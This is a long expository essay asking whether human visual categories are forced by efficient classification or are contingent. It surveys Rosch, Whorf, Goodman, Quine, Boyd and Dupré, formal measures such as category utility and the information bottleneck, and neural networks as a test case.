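# Are Human Visual Categories Arbitrary, or Nearly Forced by Efficient Classification?

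## The question: are our visual categories forced or chosen?

Visual categorisation is the act of treating things that look different as things of one kind. Most people who see a photograph of a brown boxer lying on a lawn say "dog", and almost anyone would group it with photographs of poodles and terriers. But it could go just as well with other brown things, other pictures of lawns, or things that deter burglars. *Ad Hoc Categories* (Barsalou, 2026) gives a stranger grouping by use, in which children, pets and family heirlooms seem unrelated until they are considered as things to save from a house fire. Nothing in the photograph rules out any of these groupings.

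In *How Shall a Thing Be Called?* (1958), the psychologist of language Roger Brown pointed out that a dog on the lawn can also be correctly called a boxer, a quadruped, an animate being or the landlord's Prince. He first considered whether adults prefer short, common words. This would explain why they say "dog" rather than "quadruped", but not why an adult naming a pineapple for a child says "pineapple" rather than "fruit", which is shorter and more frequent. Frequency also leaves unexplained why a name became frequent in the first place. Brown's own answer was that the usual name for a thing is at the "level of usual utility". Any dime buys what any other dime buys, so dimes share a name and have no proper names. A dog's household treats it differently from other dogs and calls it Prince, while other people just call it a dog.

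Psychologists now call the level of "dog" the basic level, the one people use first when naming things, below "animal" and above "poodle". The basic level is one feature of a viewer's ontology of visual concepts, which is the whole set of categories the viewer uses to sort what it sees, with their boundaries, levels and similarities. A category is *forced* if almost any efficient learner would reach it from the same images and tasks. It is *contingent* if an equally efficient learner could lack it, because it depends on a particular body, need, language or history. Whether concepts reflect a structure already in the world or help to impose one is an old question that is still open. Lupyan (2026) lists it among the subjects of the field in *Categorization*.

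### The two extreme answers

For much of the twentieth century, anthropologists and psychologists tended to treat categories as originally arbitrary. The anthropologist Edmund Leach wrote in 1964 that a young child perceives its surroundings as a continuum with no intrinsically separate things in it, and that adults then teach the child to lay a "discriminating grid" of named things over it. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues quoted this passage as typical in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976).

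Whorf (1940), in *Science and Linguistics*, had already argued that the grid comes from language: "We dissect nature along lines laid down by our native languages." According to Whorf, Hopi has one noun for everything that flies except birds, including insects, aeroplanes and aviators. This example is weaker than the thesis, because someone who uses a single word for insects and aeroplanes may still see them as very different. Whorf himself adds that Hopi speakers have no difficulty with the word, since the situation makes clear which flying thing they mean.

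The psychologists Bruner, Goodnow and Austin (1956) noted in *A Study of Thinking* that people can tell millions of colours apart but get by with a dozen or so colour names. They concluded that categories "exist as inventions, not as discoveries". On this view, the similarities between things limit how a person can group them but do not settle it. An invented category still has to help its user predict, however, so the choice is not purely a matter of whim. If only a few groupings predict well, people working separately might well invent the same ones.

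Rosch and her colleagues disagreed with Leach, opening their paper with the claim that human categorisations of the concrete world are "not arbitrary but highly determined". They argued that the world has structure, in that some attributes occur together more often than others. Creatures with feathers are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur are, and things that look like chairs are more likely to support someone sitting on them than things that look like cats are. Leach's view would be reasonable, they argued, only if every attribute occurred with every other equally often.

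The other half of the argument is that an organism has to balance prediction against effort. Finer distinctions let it predict more about a thing from knowing its kind, but they take effort to make, and many make no difference to its purpose. On this account, the best compromise is to draw boundaries around clusters of attributes, at the most inclusive level where the members of a class still have a lot in common. "Chair" is at that level. When Rosch's team asked students to list the attributes of objects and had judges correct the lists, the final list for "furniture" was empty, the list for "chair" included legs, a seat, a back and several other attributes, and the list for "kitchen chair" added nothing to the one for "chair". The paper also offers a formal measure of how good a category is, which belongs with the mathematics.

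Rosch and colleagues used "highly determined" in a limited sense. They claimed that the principle by which categories form is universal, but expressly not that their content is, because surroundings differ from place to place and people differ in what they know. Most of their students treated "airplane" as the basic level, but one participant, a former airplane mechanic, listed far more attributes than the others, handled the engines of different planes in different ways, and pictured planes from underneath. Field studies of plant names had led the team to expect "oak" and "maple" at the basic level, but for these city-dwelling students it was "tree". The researchers attributed this to the students' ignorance of trees, which is plausible, but it also shows how much the theory allows categories to depend on what the viewer knows.

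Two years later, Rosch opened *Principles of Categorization* with a list of animals from Jorge Luis Borges, supposedly taken from a Chinese encyclopedia. Its categories include animals that belong to the Emperor, stray dogs, and animals that have just broken a flower vase. Rosch observed that no culture sorts animals this way. Categories are therefore not completely arbitrary, but there could still be one reasonable scheme or many.

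The same chapter raises a more serious difficulty for the 1976 argument. Rosch now doubted her earlier view that attributes simply exist in the world. "Seat" means little to someone who does not yet know what a chair is. A piano is large for furniture but small for a building. "You eat on it", said of a table, presupposes people and their meals. If the attributes come partly from the categories, it is less impressive that the categories fit them. Rosch suggested that, as languages evolve, people redefine attributes to suit their categories and revise categories that drift too far from the facts. She conceded that this gives the analyst no clear place to start.

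By 1984, researchers were describing the arbitrary view in the past tense, as Tversky and Hemenway (1984) did in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*. The psychologist Gregory Murphy takes a middle position. In *How We Sort the World*, an interview in The MIT Press Reader, he calls the division into categories often arbitrary, "not completely, but in some respects". It is harder to specify in which respects categories are arbitrary.

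### What could be forced

"Category" tends to refer to three things, each of which could be forced to a different degree. Low-level features are the edges, patches of colour and textures from which a visual system builds everything else. A similarity structure is a table of how alike each pair of images is to a given viewer. Category boundaries mark where one class ends and the next begins, and each class has a name.

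The same similarity ratings can produce different categories, depending on the threshold for grouping. Suppose a viewer rates each pair of four pictures (a boxer, a poodle, a cat and a chair) for similarity from 0 to 1. The two dogs score 0.9 with each other, either dog scores 0.6 with the cat, and every animal scores 0.1 with the chair. If the viewer groups pictures that score above 0.8, the categories are dogs, a cat and a chair. If the threshold is 0.5, they are animals and a chair. Two viewers could therefore agree on every similarity and still differ over whether "dog" or "animal" is the natural class. But no threshold would group the boxer with the chair and the poodle with the cat. So if the similarity structure were forced, it would rule out a great many categories without determining a single set.

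Lupyan's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites a real case of this kind, a study of speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese, who divide containers differently among words like "box" and "jar". The differences in naming did not predict how the same people sorted the containers by similarity. Whorf's Hopi noun may be another such case, so evidence about vocabulary cannot settle a question about perceived likeness.

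Researchers often estimate a similarity structure with an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. Given a boxer, a cat and a chair, most people would presumably pick the chair. Given a brown dog, a brown chair and a white cat, the choice shows whether colour or kind weighs more. Researchers combine the choices from many triples into a table of similarities, which they can then summarise with a modest number of *dimensions*, each a single graded property such as "round" or "food-related".

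Category boundaries could be drawn in an enormous number of ways. A *labelling* assigns each image in a set to one of several classes, whether or not people would recognise the classes. Twenty photographs and two classes allow 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, labellings, and "dog" against "not dog" is one of them. Anyone who claims that this labelling is forced has to explain what rules out the others.

### What could do the forcing

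The most obvious thing that could force our categories is the images themselves, since feathers and wings tend to appear together in them. But a category may be forced by one collection of images and not by another. Rosch and her colleagues noticed that, across all of North America, oaks and maples overlap in leaf shape, tree shape and seed type. The ethnobiologist Brent Berlin replied that the people who make folk classifications live in one ecological zone and meet only a few varieties of each, and the difference between those few oaks and maples can be plain.

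Tasks also constrain which categories people use. In Murphy's example, someone who raises corn needs to tell seed corn from fodder, while everyone else just sees corn. The definition of "forced" holds the task fixed, so a category can be forced for anyone with a certain task and still be contingent in a wider sense, because another creature would never have that task. For example, given a human stomach and the need to fill it, a good learner will arrive at something close to the human category "edible", but that category depends on the stomach as well as the images.

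Categories also depend on the learner's senses and body. The senses limit which attributes are available, and Rosch noted that a dog's world must include attributes of smell that people cannot perceive. The body affects which parts of an object matter. Tversky and Hemenway reanalysed the attribute lists from Rosch's experiments and found that parts, such as handles, blades and legs, made up 64% of the attributes at the basic level for everyday objects, against 20% at the level of "tool" or "furniture". Parts connect an object's appearance to its function, which helps to explain why the basic level is so informative. But handles are sized for human hands, and seats are set at a height for human sitters. Some of the structure "in the world" of artefacts is there because people built it to suit their own bodies, so living kinds are a cleaner test.

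A learner also has an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. A learner shown three brown dogs labelled with the same word might extend that word to all dogs or to all brown animals. Both generalisations fit the examples, so the learner's bias determines which one it adopts.

The last source of constraint is the community that shares words. Whorf held that its terms are obligatory, since nobody can talk without accepting them. Brown gave the example of a child who calls every four-legged animal "dog". The child has formed a good category, but instead of supplying the word "quadruped" for it, the parents make the child narrow "dog" to its usual range. Brown thought such correction was necessary because, for dogs, people, flowers and insects, the built-in tendencies of perception "do not force any single scheme of categorization".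 Rosch's thesis comes close to directly denying this.

### Why neural networks are useful here

These constraints are hard to separate in people, because everyone has a human body and grew up among speakers. An artificial neural network learns without a human body or a childhood. It is a program that processes an image in stages. The image enters as a grid of pixel values, and each stage uses adjustable weights to combine the numbers from the stage before. The pattern of numbers that encodes an image is the network's *representation* of it; in a brain, the representation is a pattern of neural activity. Researchers can measure how similar the patterns are for every pair of photographs, which gives the network's similarity structure, and then compare that structure with a human one.

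Training adjusts the network's weights. In *supervised training*, people label each photograph, the network predicts the label, and a procedure repeatedly shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, until the network labels new photographs well. If such a network separates dogs from cats, that is not evidence that the distinction is forced, because people supplied it. *Self-supervised training* uses only the images. The network may be trained to fill in a hidden part of a photograph, or to give similar representations to two versions of a photograph that have been cropped and recoloured differently. If a dog category emerges from this training, it did not come from human labels.

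A model's human-like categories may still come from people through its training images. Photographers choose what to photograph and tend to centre it, and engineers who recolour copies of the pictures are choosing to make colour count for less. Models that also learn from text absorb more human influence. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) tested two such models, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo, on 28,250 pictures from 565 everyday categories, asking them to name the main subject in as few words as possible. The basic-level word appeared in 60% of Llama's answers and 52% of Molmo's. When the prompt told the models to answer as experts, the figures fell to 54% and 49%, and human experts shift in the same direction. The count is rough, since an answer without the expected word might be a synonym or a mistake. The paper attributes the pattern to the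 human data on which the models trained. That is the likely explanation, although the study had no model without such data for comparison, and it means the human-like naming cannot count as an independent discovery of the basic level.

However, an experimenter can control how networks learn. The experimenter can train many of them on the same images from different random starting weights, then measure *universality*, the degree to which the same feature or dimension reappears in each. The experimenter can also change the images, labels or task one at a time, which is impossible with a child.

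The answer matters in practice to AI researchers. If categories are forced, a capable network should have largely the same concepts as people, and people who inspect the network should be able to understand them. If categories are contingent, a network could see as well as a person while using concepts that no human language has a word for.

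## Philosophical arguments about which groupings are natural

Rosch argued that attributes come in clusters and that good categories follow the clusters. Any such argument starts from a list of attributes that someone has to choose. In the 1960s the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if the list contains every possible attribute, the clusters disappear. He called this the ugly duckling theorem, after the Hans Christian Andersen story, because on a complete list a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

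### The ugly duckling theorem

The simplest proof is by counting classes. A class here is any selection from n objects, however odd. Each object is either in or out, so there are 2ⁿ possible classes. If a class must contain two particular objects, each of the other n − 2 can still be in or out, so 2ⁿ⁻² classes contain both. This number is the same for every pair of objects.

Suppose the objects are two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D. There are 2³ = 8 possible classes: the empty class, {A}, {B}, {D}, {A, B}, {A, D}, {B, D} and {A, B, D}. The swans share two of these classes, {A, B} and {A, B, D}. Each swan also shares two with the duckling, the class containing just that pair and {A, B, D}. If resemblance is the number of classes two things share, divided by the number that contain at least one of them, every pair has a resemblance of 2/6, or one third. Similarly, twenty photographs have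 1,048,576 possible classes, and any two photographs share 262,144 of them, whether they show two boxers or a boxer and a chair.

One might object that {A, D} is only a list of two birds, not a property they share. Watanabe's own version of the argument, which Blumson sets out in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, avoids this objection by counting predicates, such as "is white", and all their combinations with "and", "or" and "not". A thrown die has six basic predicates, from "lands one" to "lands six". Every other predicate about the number it lands on is equivalent to some of these joined by "or", so there are 2⁶ = 64 in total. Throws of two and four share 16 of these, including "lands on an even number", which makes them seem alike. Throws of two and five also share 16, including "lands two or five".

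The obvious solution is to admit only genuine properties, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes contrivances like "lands two or five". Requiring that something actually has the property excludes none of the predicates that a bird satisfies. If only the most specific predicates count, no two different things share any. The philosopher David Armstrong excluded negative and "or" properties, but allowed two properties to combine with "and" if something has both. Following an argument by John Bacon, Blumson shows that this rule also fails. If "red" and "square" are both properties of a tile, then so is "red and square". But "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or red and square", which joins two properties with "or", so the rule excludes "red". The rule can be obeyed only if each thing has a single property, and then no two different things resemble each other.

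Blumson's solution is to keep all the properties but give them different weights. A list of approved properties is a special case, with a weight of 1 for everything on the list and 0 for everything else. In the bird example, if {A, B} counts five times and every other class once, the classes that contain at least one of the swans have a total weight of 10. The swans share 6 of that, so they score 0.6, while swan A and the duckling score 0.2. If the extra weight goes to {B, D} instead, swan B and the duckling become the pair that scores 0.6.

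Logic puts some limits on the weights we give shared properties. Blumson argues that a specific property should count for at least as much as a more general one that follows from it, so sharing "scarlet" counts for at least as much as sharing "red". Sharing "red or orange" should also count for more than sharing "yellow or purple", because red looks more like orange than yellow looks like purple. Blumson's rules allow this but don't require it, so the reason has to come from outside logic. Nelson Goodman took the weights to measure importance, which depends on who is comparing and why, while David Lewis took them to measure an objective naturalness. If Lewis is right, there is an objective standard for all good learners to converge on.

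### Grue, and the case against similarity

Goodman had already found a related problem with prediction. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he called a thing *grue* if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. If the date is the start of 2050, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but only the second implies that emeralds first examined in 2050 will be blue.

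"Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. Suppose *bleen* applies to blue things examined before 2050 and to green things not examined before then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as applying to grue things examined before 2050 and to bleen things not examined before then. The two vocabularies are logically symmetrical. Watanabe later proved a general theorem, in *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), that covers both the grue emeralds and the ugly duckling.

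Goodman's "grue" problem also arises for images. A learner that has seen a thousand photographs labeled "dog" could conclude that the word means "a dog if the photograph is one of these thousand, and a chair otherwise". All thousand photographs are consistent with this definition. Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better *entrenched* than "grue", meaning that people have used it in predictions far more often. On that account, the choice of categories depends on the history of a language, and a learner with a different history could reasonably have different categories.

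Goodman (2020), in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, the French edition of his 1972 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, extends the criticism to similarity itself. Any two things are alike in some respect, so calling them alike means little without naming the respect. Naming it makes the word "similar" unnecessary, since "similar in being red" just means that both things are red. The respects that matter also change with the situation. A bystander at an airport may compare suitcases by colour and shape, but the pilot cares about their weight and the owners care about their destinations. Given a glass of water, a glass of colourless hydrochloric acid and a glass of water coloured red with vegetable dye, someone comparing colours would group the first two, but someone who is thirsty would group the first and third.

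Two of Goodman's other points apply directly to how researchers measure categories. First, a table of similarities between pairs does not show what all the members of a category have in common. If one disc is half red and half blue, another is half blue and half yellow, and a third is half yellow and half red, every pair shares a colour but no colour is common to all three. Second, Goodman argued that experiments which map sensory qualities by asking people for comparisons create a standard of similarity instead of reading off an existing one. The same objection applies to odd-one-out tasks, because people may choose differently when they want a drink than when they are judging pictures on a screen.

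But these examples support a weaker conclusion than the one Goodman is known for. An aircraft can carry only so much, so any competent pilot would sort the luggage the same way. Goodman himself accepted that similarity is definite once the context is fixed. His examples show that no single way of sorting things is best for every purpose, but they leave open the possibility that a given task forces particular categories.

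### Needing a bias and having an arbitrary one

The theorem and the grue puzzle show that a learner can generalise only if it has an inductive bias, meaning that it favours some ways of labelling things over others before it sees any examples. Suppose a learner treats all 1,048,576 ways of labelling twenty photographs as "dog" or "not dog" as equally likely, and a teacher gives it the correct labels for nineteen of them. The two labellings that remain differ only on the last photograph, and the learner has no reason to prefer either.

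Classification requires some bias, but that does not make all biases equally good. The theorem does not address how well different weightings predict, because it does not involve prediction. Giving every class the same weight is itself a choice of weighting, and it is useless for learning.

An efficient learner also has a reason to avoid the strange definition of "dog", because using it would mean remembering all thousand training photographs and checking each new picture against them. Similarly, a creature that used "grue" would need to know the date as well as see the colour. Goodman's symmetry between "green" and "grue" therefore does not hold for a learner built in roughly the usual way. What counts as simple still depends on the learner's machinery, and the effort of using each definition would be different for a device that could tell the date easily but saw colour poorly.

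Anyone who thinks that the weighting is arbitrary must also explain why some classifications work better than others. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, points out that even philosophers who deny that there are real kinds accept that some do. If this is not because the better ones match something in the world, there has to be another reason. "Round and green things" includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, and someone who knows that a thing is in that class can infer nothing further about it. Someone who knows that a thing is a dog can guess a lot about its insides and behaviour that no photograph shows. "Dog" is therefore the more useful category, and the difference does not come from the words.

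### Quine: similarity as an evolved sense

In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) traced the grue puzzle to "an innate flair that we have for natural kinds". People expect the next emerald to be green because green things look alike to them and grue things do not. Quine thought this sense of similarity was part of our animal inheritance. Insofar as it leads to successful predictions, he thought it was presumably a product of natural selection, since creatures that keep getting their inductions wrong tend to die before reproducing.

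This explains why human similarity judgements work better than chance, but it does not fully answer Goodman. Selection could have eliminated creatures whose version of "grue" switched colour at some date in the past, because their predictions would have failed. But it cannot yet have acted against creatures whose version switches in 2050, because so far they have behaved exactly like creatures that use "green". Expecting their predictions to fail in 2050 is another induction. This would not have troubled Quine much, since he was willing to use science to explain why science works, but it is a serious gap for anyone who wants a justification of induction from outside science.

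A further problem with arguing that evolution forces categories is that selection favours whatever distinctions help an organism survive and reproduce in its particular surroundings. Quine's own example is colour. He wrote that "Color is king in our innate quality space," a line quoted in Khalidi's *Naturalizing Kinds*, but added that it has no special standing in the universe at large. Magnus's *Scientific Enquiry and Natural Kinds* discusses kinds that are relative to an agent, such as the alarm categories of meerkats. Meerkats benefit from grouping eagles with hawks and putting jackals in a separate group, because danger from the air calls for a different escape from danger on the ground. Those categories fit real facts about predators, but they are of no use to an animal too big for an eagle to carry off.

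Evolutionary tuning alone supports only categories that are useful to one species. To show that a category is forced, one must also show that nearly every creature faces the same regularities and benefits from the same distinctions. This is plausible for the distinction between solid objects and empty space, which almost any animal that moves around needs to make, but much less plausible for "chair" or "edible". Settling the question takes empirical evidence, such as comparisons between species, rather than philosophical argument.

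Quine also thought that people outgrow their inherited sense of similarity. Chemists compare samples by their molecules instead of their colour, and biologists compare organisms by ancestry or genes. Khalidi gives the example of "vertebrate", which first meant an animal with a spinal column. As biologists came to define the group by common descent, they found that it included some animals without one. These revisions count against the idea that the evolved categories were forced. But they also suggest that learners with different starting biases could reach the same categories if they kept testing their predictions. People needed experiments and instruments to reach them, and a learner trained only on photographs has neither.

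It is not obvious how far Quine took similarity and natural kinds to be features of the world. Hubálek (2025), in *On Two Underappreciated Motifs of Quine's Naturalism*, quotes a note in which Quine calls relative similarity objective and then, two sentences later, says that similarity is "projected on the world from our associations". In the same note, Quine denies that natural kinds are objective and remarks that biological species are unusually clean-cut. Hubálek reads Quine as holding that the world we live in is both made and found, with no clear way to separate the two.

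### Boyd: clusters with a cause

Richard Boyd attributes more of the structure of categories to the world. *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (Boyd, 1991) describes many natural kinds as clusters of properties that often occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Boyd calls them *homeostatic property clusters*, by analogy with the processes that keep a body's temperature steady. His main example is biological species. Members of a sexually reproducing species tend to share a body plan, a physiology and a set of behaviours, partly because they interbreed and so keep exchanging genes. No single property has to be present in every member, so a three-legged dog that cannot bark is still a dog.

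This gives Rosch's clusters of attributes a physical explanation. It also suggests a way to weight classes in the ugly duckling theorem. A class should count for more if some process makes its members alike in ways beyond those used to define it. "Swan" passes this test, unlike the class made up of swan A and the duckling. "Grue" fails it, though "green" passes, because whatever makes emeralds green does not depend on when anyone examines them.

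The philosopher Ian Hacking objected that people, not nature, collectively decide what belongs in a family of loosely similar things. Boyd replied that the vagueness of a species comes from nature too. New species form through populations intermediate between the old species and the new one, so a definition with a perfectly sharp boundary would misdescribe how they form. A category's central members could therefore be forced even if its boundary is vague, and two good learners might disagree about borderline cases without either being wrong.

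Boyd did not think that every category is like this. He expected the definition of "gene" to owe very little to convention and the definition of "fish fork" to be largely arbitrary, because nobody needs the category to explain anything. Legal marriage falls in between. But even a conventional category can support predictions. Khalidi's example is that in many societies, unmarried men differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment. "Chair" may be similar. People build chairs to suit human bodies, but a learner with no body could still find out from pictures of human rooms that legs, seats and backs occur together.

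Boyd's account is difficult to apply to visual categories for two reasons. First, mechanisms exist at several levels. Breeders keep poodles alike, interbreeding keeps dogs alike, and common descent gives mammals much of what they share, so the account supports all three categories without explaining why people say "dog" first. Second, the mechanisms are mostly invisible. A whale looks much like a big fish, and what makes it a mammal can't be seen from the outside. Boyd's argument is about the categories needed for explanation and prediction in general, and a learner that has only images may be unable to find some of them.

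### Dupré: many real classifications

The philosopher John Dupré holds that there are a great many real kinds, possibly more than human categories can capture, and that they cut across one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* lists this view, called promiscuous realism, as one of three main views of the subject, along with Boyd's and essentialism. Essentialism holds that every member of a kind has some defining property, as all atoms of gold have the same number of protons. John Stuart Mill had described a case of cross-cutting groupings in 1843. A zoologist sorts fossils into families that match those of living species, so a fossil shellfish goes with modern shellfish. A geologist sorts the same fossils by the period they come from, so the shellfish goes with the ferns of its own period. Both schemes support predictions, and neither is a cruder version of the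 other.

Khalidi expects scientific categories to replace everyday ones when both serve roughly the same purpose, as with kinds of disease, but not when their purposes differ. Cooks, for example, can keep their own way of grouping plants whatever botanists discover.

Dupré's view risks making real kinds so numerous that it is no achievement for a category to match one. Magnus calls this "the menace of triviality". Dupré's view avoids it only if some groupings are not real kinds, and on most accounts many are not. Mill thought that Linnaeus's classification of plants by the number of stamens and pistils in their flowers was artificial, because plants with the same number had little else in common. Many classifications can be real even if nearly all possible ones are worthless. Twenty photographs, for example, can form about a million different classes, but perhaps only a few dozen of those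 would help anyone predict anything.

Pluralism also does not make categories contingent in the sense defined earlier. If two geologists with the same fossils and the same question would divide them in the same way, the categories are forced for that task, no matter how many other schemes exist. Dupré's view would imply contingency only if different schemes served the same task equally well. The fossil example does not show this, because the zoologist and the geologist have different tasks.

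### What each position predicts about an unrelated learner

If a learner with no human ancestors, body or language studied the same photographs as a person and had to predict the same things about them, the ugly duckling theorem would imply only that the learner had some bias. The theorem is compatible with the learner's categories matching people's completely or not at all.

On Goodman's account, the learner's categories should depend on its history and interests, so two such learners with different histories could succeed equally well and still sort the pictures differently. If many of them agreed with one another and with people, someone who accepts this account would look for a shared influence, such as the human choices behind the photographs.

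On Quine's account, this learner should start with a different sense of similarity from ours, because natural selection did not shape it. Colour might matter much less to it than to us, or much more. But if the learner keeps correcting its predictions, its categories should move towards ones that fit the regularities in its pictures, and some of those categories will be the same as ours.

Boyd's account makes the most specific prediction. The learner should find dogs, birds and trees wherever their shared causes leave visible traces, and it should be uncertain about roughly the same borderline cases as people are. It should separate fish forks from other forks only if the photographs or the task give it some reason to. If good learners repeatedly failed to find the living kinds, that would be strong evidence against the idea that those categories are forced by what can be seen.

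If Dupré is right, a learner's categories should depend more on its task than on its origins. It should form categories close to human ones if it has a human task, but a different task could lead it to categories that no person uses and that predict just as well.

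## Mathematical accounts of what makes a category efficient

Since the 1970s, psychologists and mathematicians have tried to find formulas that score how useful a classification is. With such a formula, one could score every way of grouping a set of objects and find the best one. If one grouping scores well above the rest, and efficient learners in effect try to raise that score, they should all arrive at it, and the grouping is forced. But every formula needs an input, such as a list of features or a statement of what the user wants to know, and most of the disagreement is about where that input comes from.

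### Cue validity

Rosch proposed *cue validity*, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has a certain attribute. If nine out of ten winged things are birds, wings have a cue validity of 0.9 for "bird". A category's cue validity is the sum of the cue validities of all its attributes. Rosch expected this sum to be highest at the basic level, which includes categories like "chair". Pieces of furniture share few attributes to add up, and the attributes of kitchen chairs are weak evidence for "kitchen chair" because other chairs have them too.

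In 1982, Gregory Murphy pointed out that the sum of cue validities cannot peak at a middle level. Every bird is an animal, so wings are at least as good a sign of "animal" as of "bird", and the same is true of any other attribute. Suppose a set contains four birds, with feathers and wings, and four fish, with scales and fins, and half of each kind are red and half are blue. For "bird", feathers and wings each have a cue validity of 1, red and blue each have 0.5, and scales and fins have 0, for a total of 3. For "animal", all six attributes have a cue validity of 1, for a total of 6. The category that includes everything in the set scores highest, even though knowing that something belongs to it doesn't help predict which of these attributes it has.

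The reverse probability, that a thing has an attribute given its category, has the opposite problem. It tends to be highest for the narrowest categories, since a robin is more certain to fly than a bird is. In 1983, Gregory Jones suggested multiplying the two probabilities. Corter and Gluck (1992) tested this in *Explaining Basic Categories* on attribute lists from Rosch's experiments, and the product was highest for the broadest category in seven of nine cases.

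### Category utility

Corter and Gluck's own measure, *category utility*, is based on the proposal that a category is useful to the extent that knowing it helps someone guess an object's features. Suppose someone has to guess whether a hidden animal from the set of eight has feathers or scales. Experiments suggest that people guess each outcome about as often as it occurs, so this person says "feathers" half the time and "scales" half the time, and is right half the time. If told that the animal is a bird, the person is always right.

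In general, a person who guesses a feature *f* as often as it occurs guesses it correctly with probability P(*f*)², or P(*f* | *c*)² after learning that the object is in category *c*. The category utility of *c* is the gain, summed over all the features and multiplied by the share of objects that are in the category:

CU(*c*) = P(*c*) × Σ [P(*f* | *c*)² − P(*f*)²]

Knowing that an animal is a bird raises the chance of guessing its covering correctly from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. The gain for limbs is also 0.5, and the gain for colour is 0 because half of the birds are red. The gains add up to 1, which is multiplied by 0.5 because half of the animals are birds, so "bird" scores 0.5. "Fish" scores the same, so sorting by kind has an average score of 0.5. Sorting by colour, into "red" and "blue", improves only the guesses about colour, and its average score is 0.25.

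| Grouping of the eight animals | All features count equally | Colour counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 0 | 0 |
| Birds and fish | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red and blue | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Four groups, by kind and colour | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Each animal alone | 0.1875 | 0.3125 |

There are 127 ways to divide the eight animals into two groups, and with equal weights none scores higher than the division into birds and fish. Unlike cue validity, the measure can also favour a middle level. "Red bird" allows better guesses than "bird", but it applies to only a quarter of the animals. The middle level's advantage comes from averaging over the categories. Without averaging, the total gain is 1 for two groups and 1.5 for four, and dividing the groups further never reduces it. Averaging therefore penalises extra categories, and a different penalty could favour a different level.

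The result also depends on how much weight each feature has. If colour has a weight of *w* and the other features have a weight of 1, sorting by colour scores 0.25*w*, while sorting by kind still scores 0.5. Colour is therefore the better basis when *w* is above 2. A creature for which red animals are poisonous might have good reason to weight colour that heavily. Whoever writes the list can also change the weights without meaning to. If the list has separate entries for the colour of the back, the belly and the tail, sorting by colour scores 0.75.

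Corter and Gluck tested the measure on lists for fruit, furniture and musical instruments. On the fruit list, basic-level categories like "apple" and "peach" scored 1.13 on average, against 0.69 for narrower ones like "Macintosh apple", and the other two lists gave similar results. "Fruit" itself scored zero, but only because the set contained nothing else. When Corter and Gluck added an imaginary rival category that shared no features with the original, the basic level scored highest in only five of nine cases, and "fruit" scored higher than "apple". When the rival shared two features with fruit, "apple" and "peach" scored higher again, so the best level depends on what else the viewer is likely to meet.

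Experiments with invented categories are a cleaner test because people have never used the names before. Murphy and Edward Smith taught people names at three levels for 16 drawings of imaginary tools. People were fastest to confirm that a drawing matched a name at the middle level, taking 678 milliseconds, compared with 723 for narrower names and 879 for broader ones. Category utility was also highest at the middle level. In another experiment, the easiest level was the top, middle or bottom one, depending on which set of drawings people had learned. Category utility was highest at the easiest level for two of the sets and tied between two levels for the third. The pattern of features can therefore produce a basic level without any effect of word length or frequency.

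### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced a more general account in 1999, called the *information bottleneck*. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Let X be the object, T the category that stands in for it, and Y whatever the user needs to know. I(X;T) is the number of bits the category carries about which object it is, and this is the complexity of the system. I(T;Y) is the number of bits it carries about Y, which is what the system preserves. The best system is the one that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

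I(X;T) − β × I(T;Y)

The number β is the amount of complexity the user will accept in return for one bit of useful information.

Sorting the eight animals into two equal groups has a complexity of one bit. If Y is the animal's covering, sorting by kind preserves all the information about it and sorting by colour preserves none. If Y is colour, the reverse is true. If Y is the animal's full description, the two ways of sorting are equally good, because each preserves one bit. Category utility was higher for sorting by kind because it counts covering and limbs separately. In this set, an animal's covering determines its limbs, so learning both provides no more information than learning one.

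Sorting by kind is also better if the user must answer a question about one of the three features, chosen at random. Knowing the kind is enough to answer two of the three questions, so sorting by kind preserves two thirds of a bit on average, while sorting by colour preserves one third. When β is below 1.5, the best system is a single group, because no distinction preserves enough information to justify the complexity it adds. Between 1.5 and 3, the best system separates birds from fish, and above 3 it uses all four groups. The airplane mechanic in Rosch's experiments may have had a higher β for planes than the other participants.

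The mathematics does not determine Y. In the best-known application, the colour words of many languages come close to the optimum, but Y there is a colour as human eyes see it. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead uses the theory of how briefly a program can describe data. It treats a division of experience as natural when the parts do not duplicate one another or add anything that was not in the experience. Splitting the description of an animal into kind and colour would pass this test, but splitting it into covering and limbs would fail, since each repeats the other. This approach does not require choosing Y, but it gives no reason to name animals by kind instead of colour.

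### Concepts as good design

In *What Are Natural Concepts?*, Douven and Gärdenfors ask which concepts an engineer should give a system that will compete for scarce resources in a world the engineer knows little about. The system has limited memory, cannot detect very small differences and has little time to learn. It must avoid mistaking poisonous mushrooms for edible ones, and it must communicate with other systems. A good set of concepts would be small enough to remember but informative enough to guide action. Each concept would be learnable from a few cases and have a typical example that represents it well and is hard to confuse with those of other concepts. They argue that natural concepts are the ones in the set that best balances these demands.

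In 1972, Johan Liljencrants and Björn Lindblom used a computer to place between 3 and 12 vowels as far apart as possible within the range of sounds a human mouth can make. For systems of three to six vowels, the results closely matched the vowels of real languages. The predictions for larger systems had more errors, possibly because speakers also prefer vowels that are easy to pronounce. An efficient arrangement can therefore predict which vowels people use, but the arrangement would be different for a creature with a different mouth.

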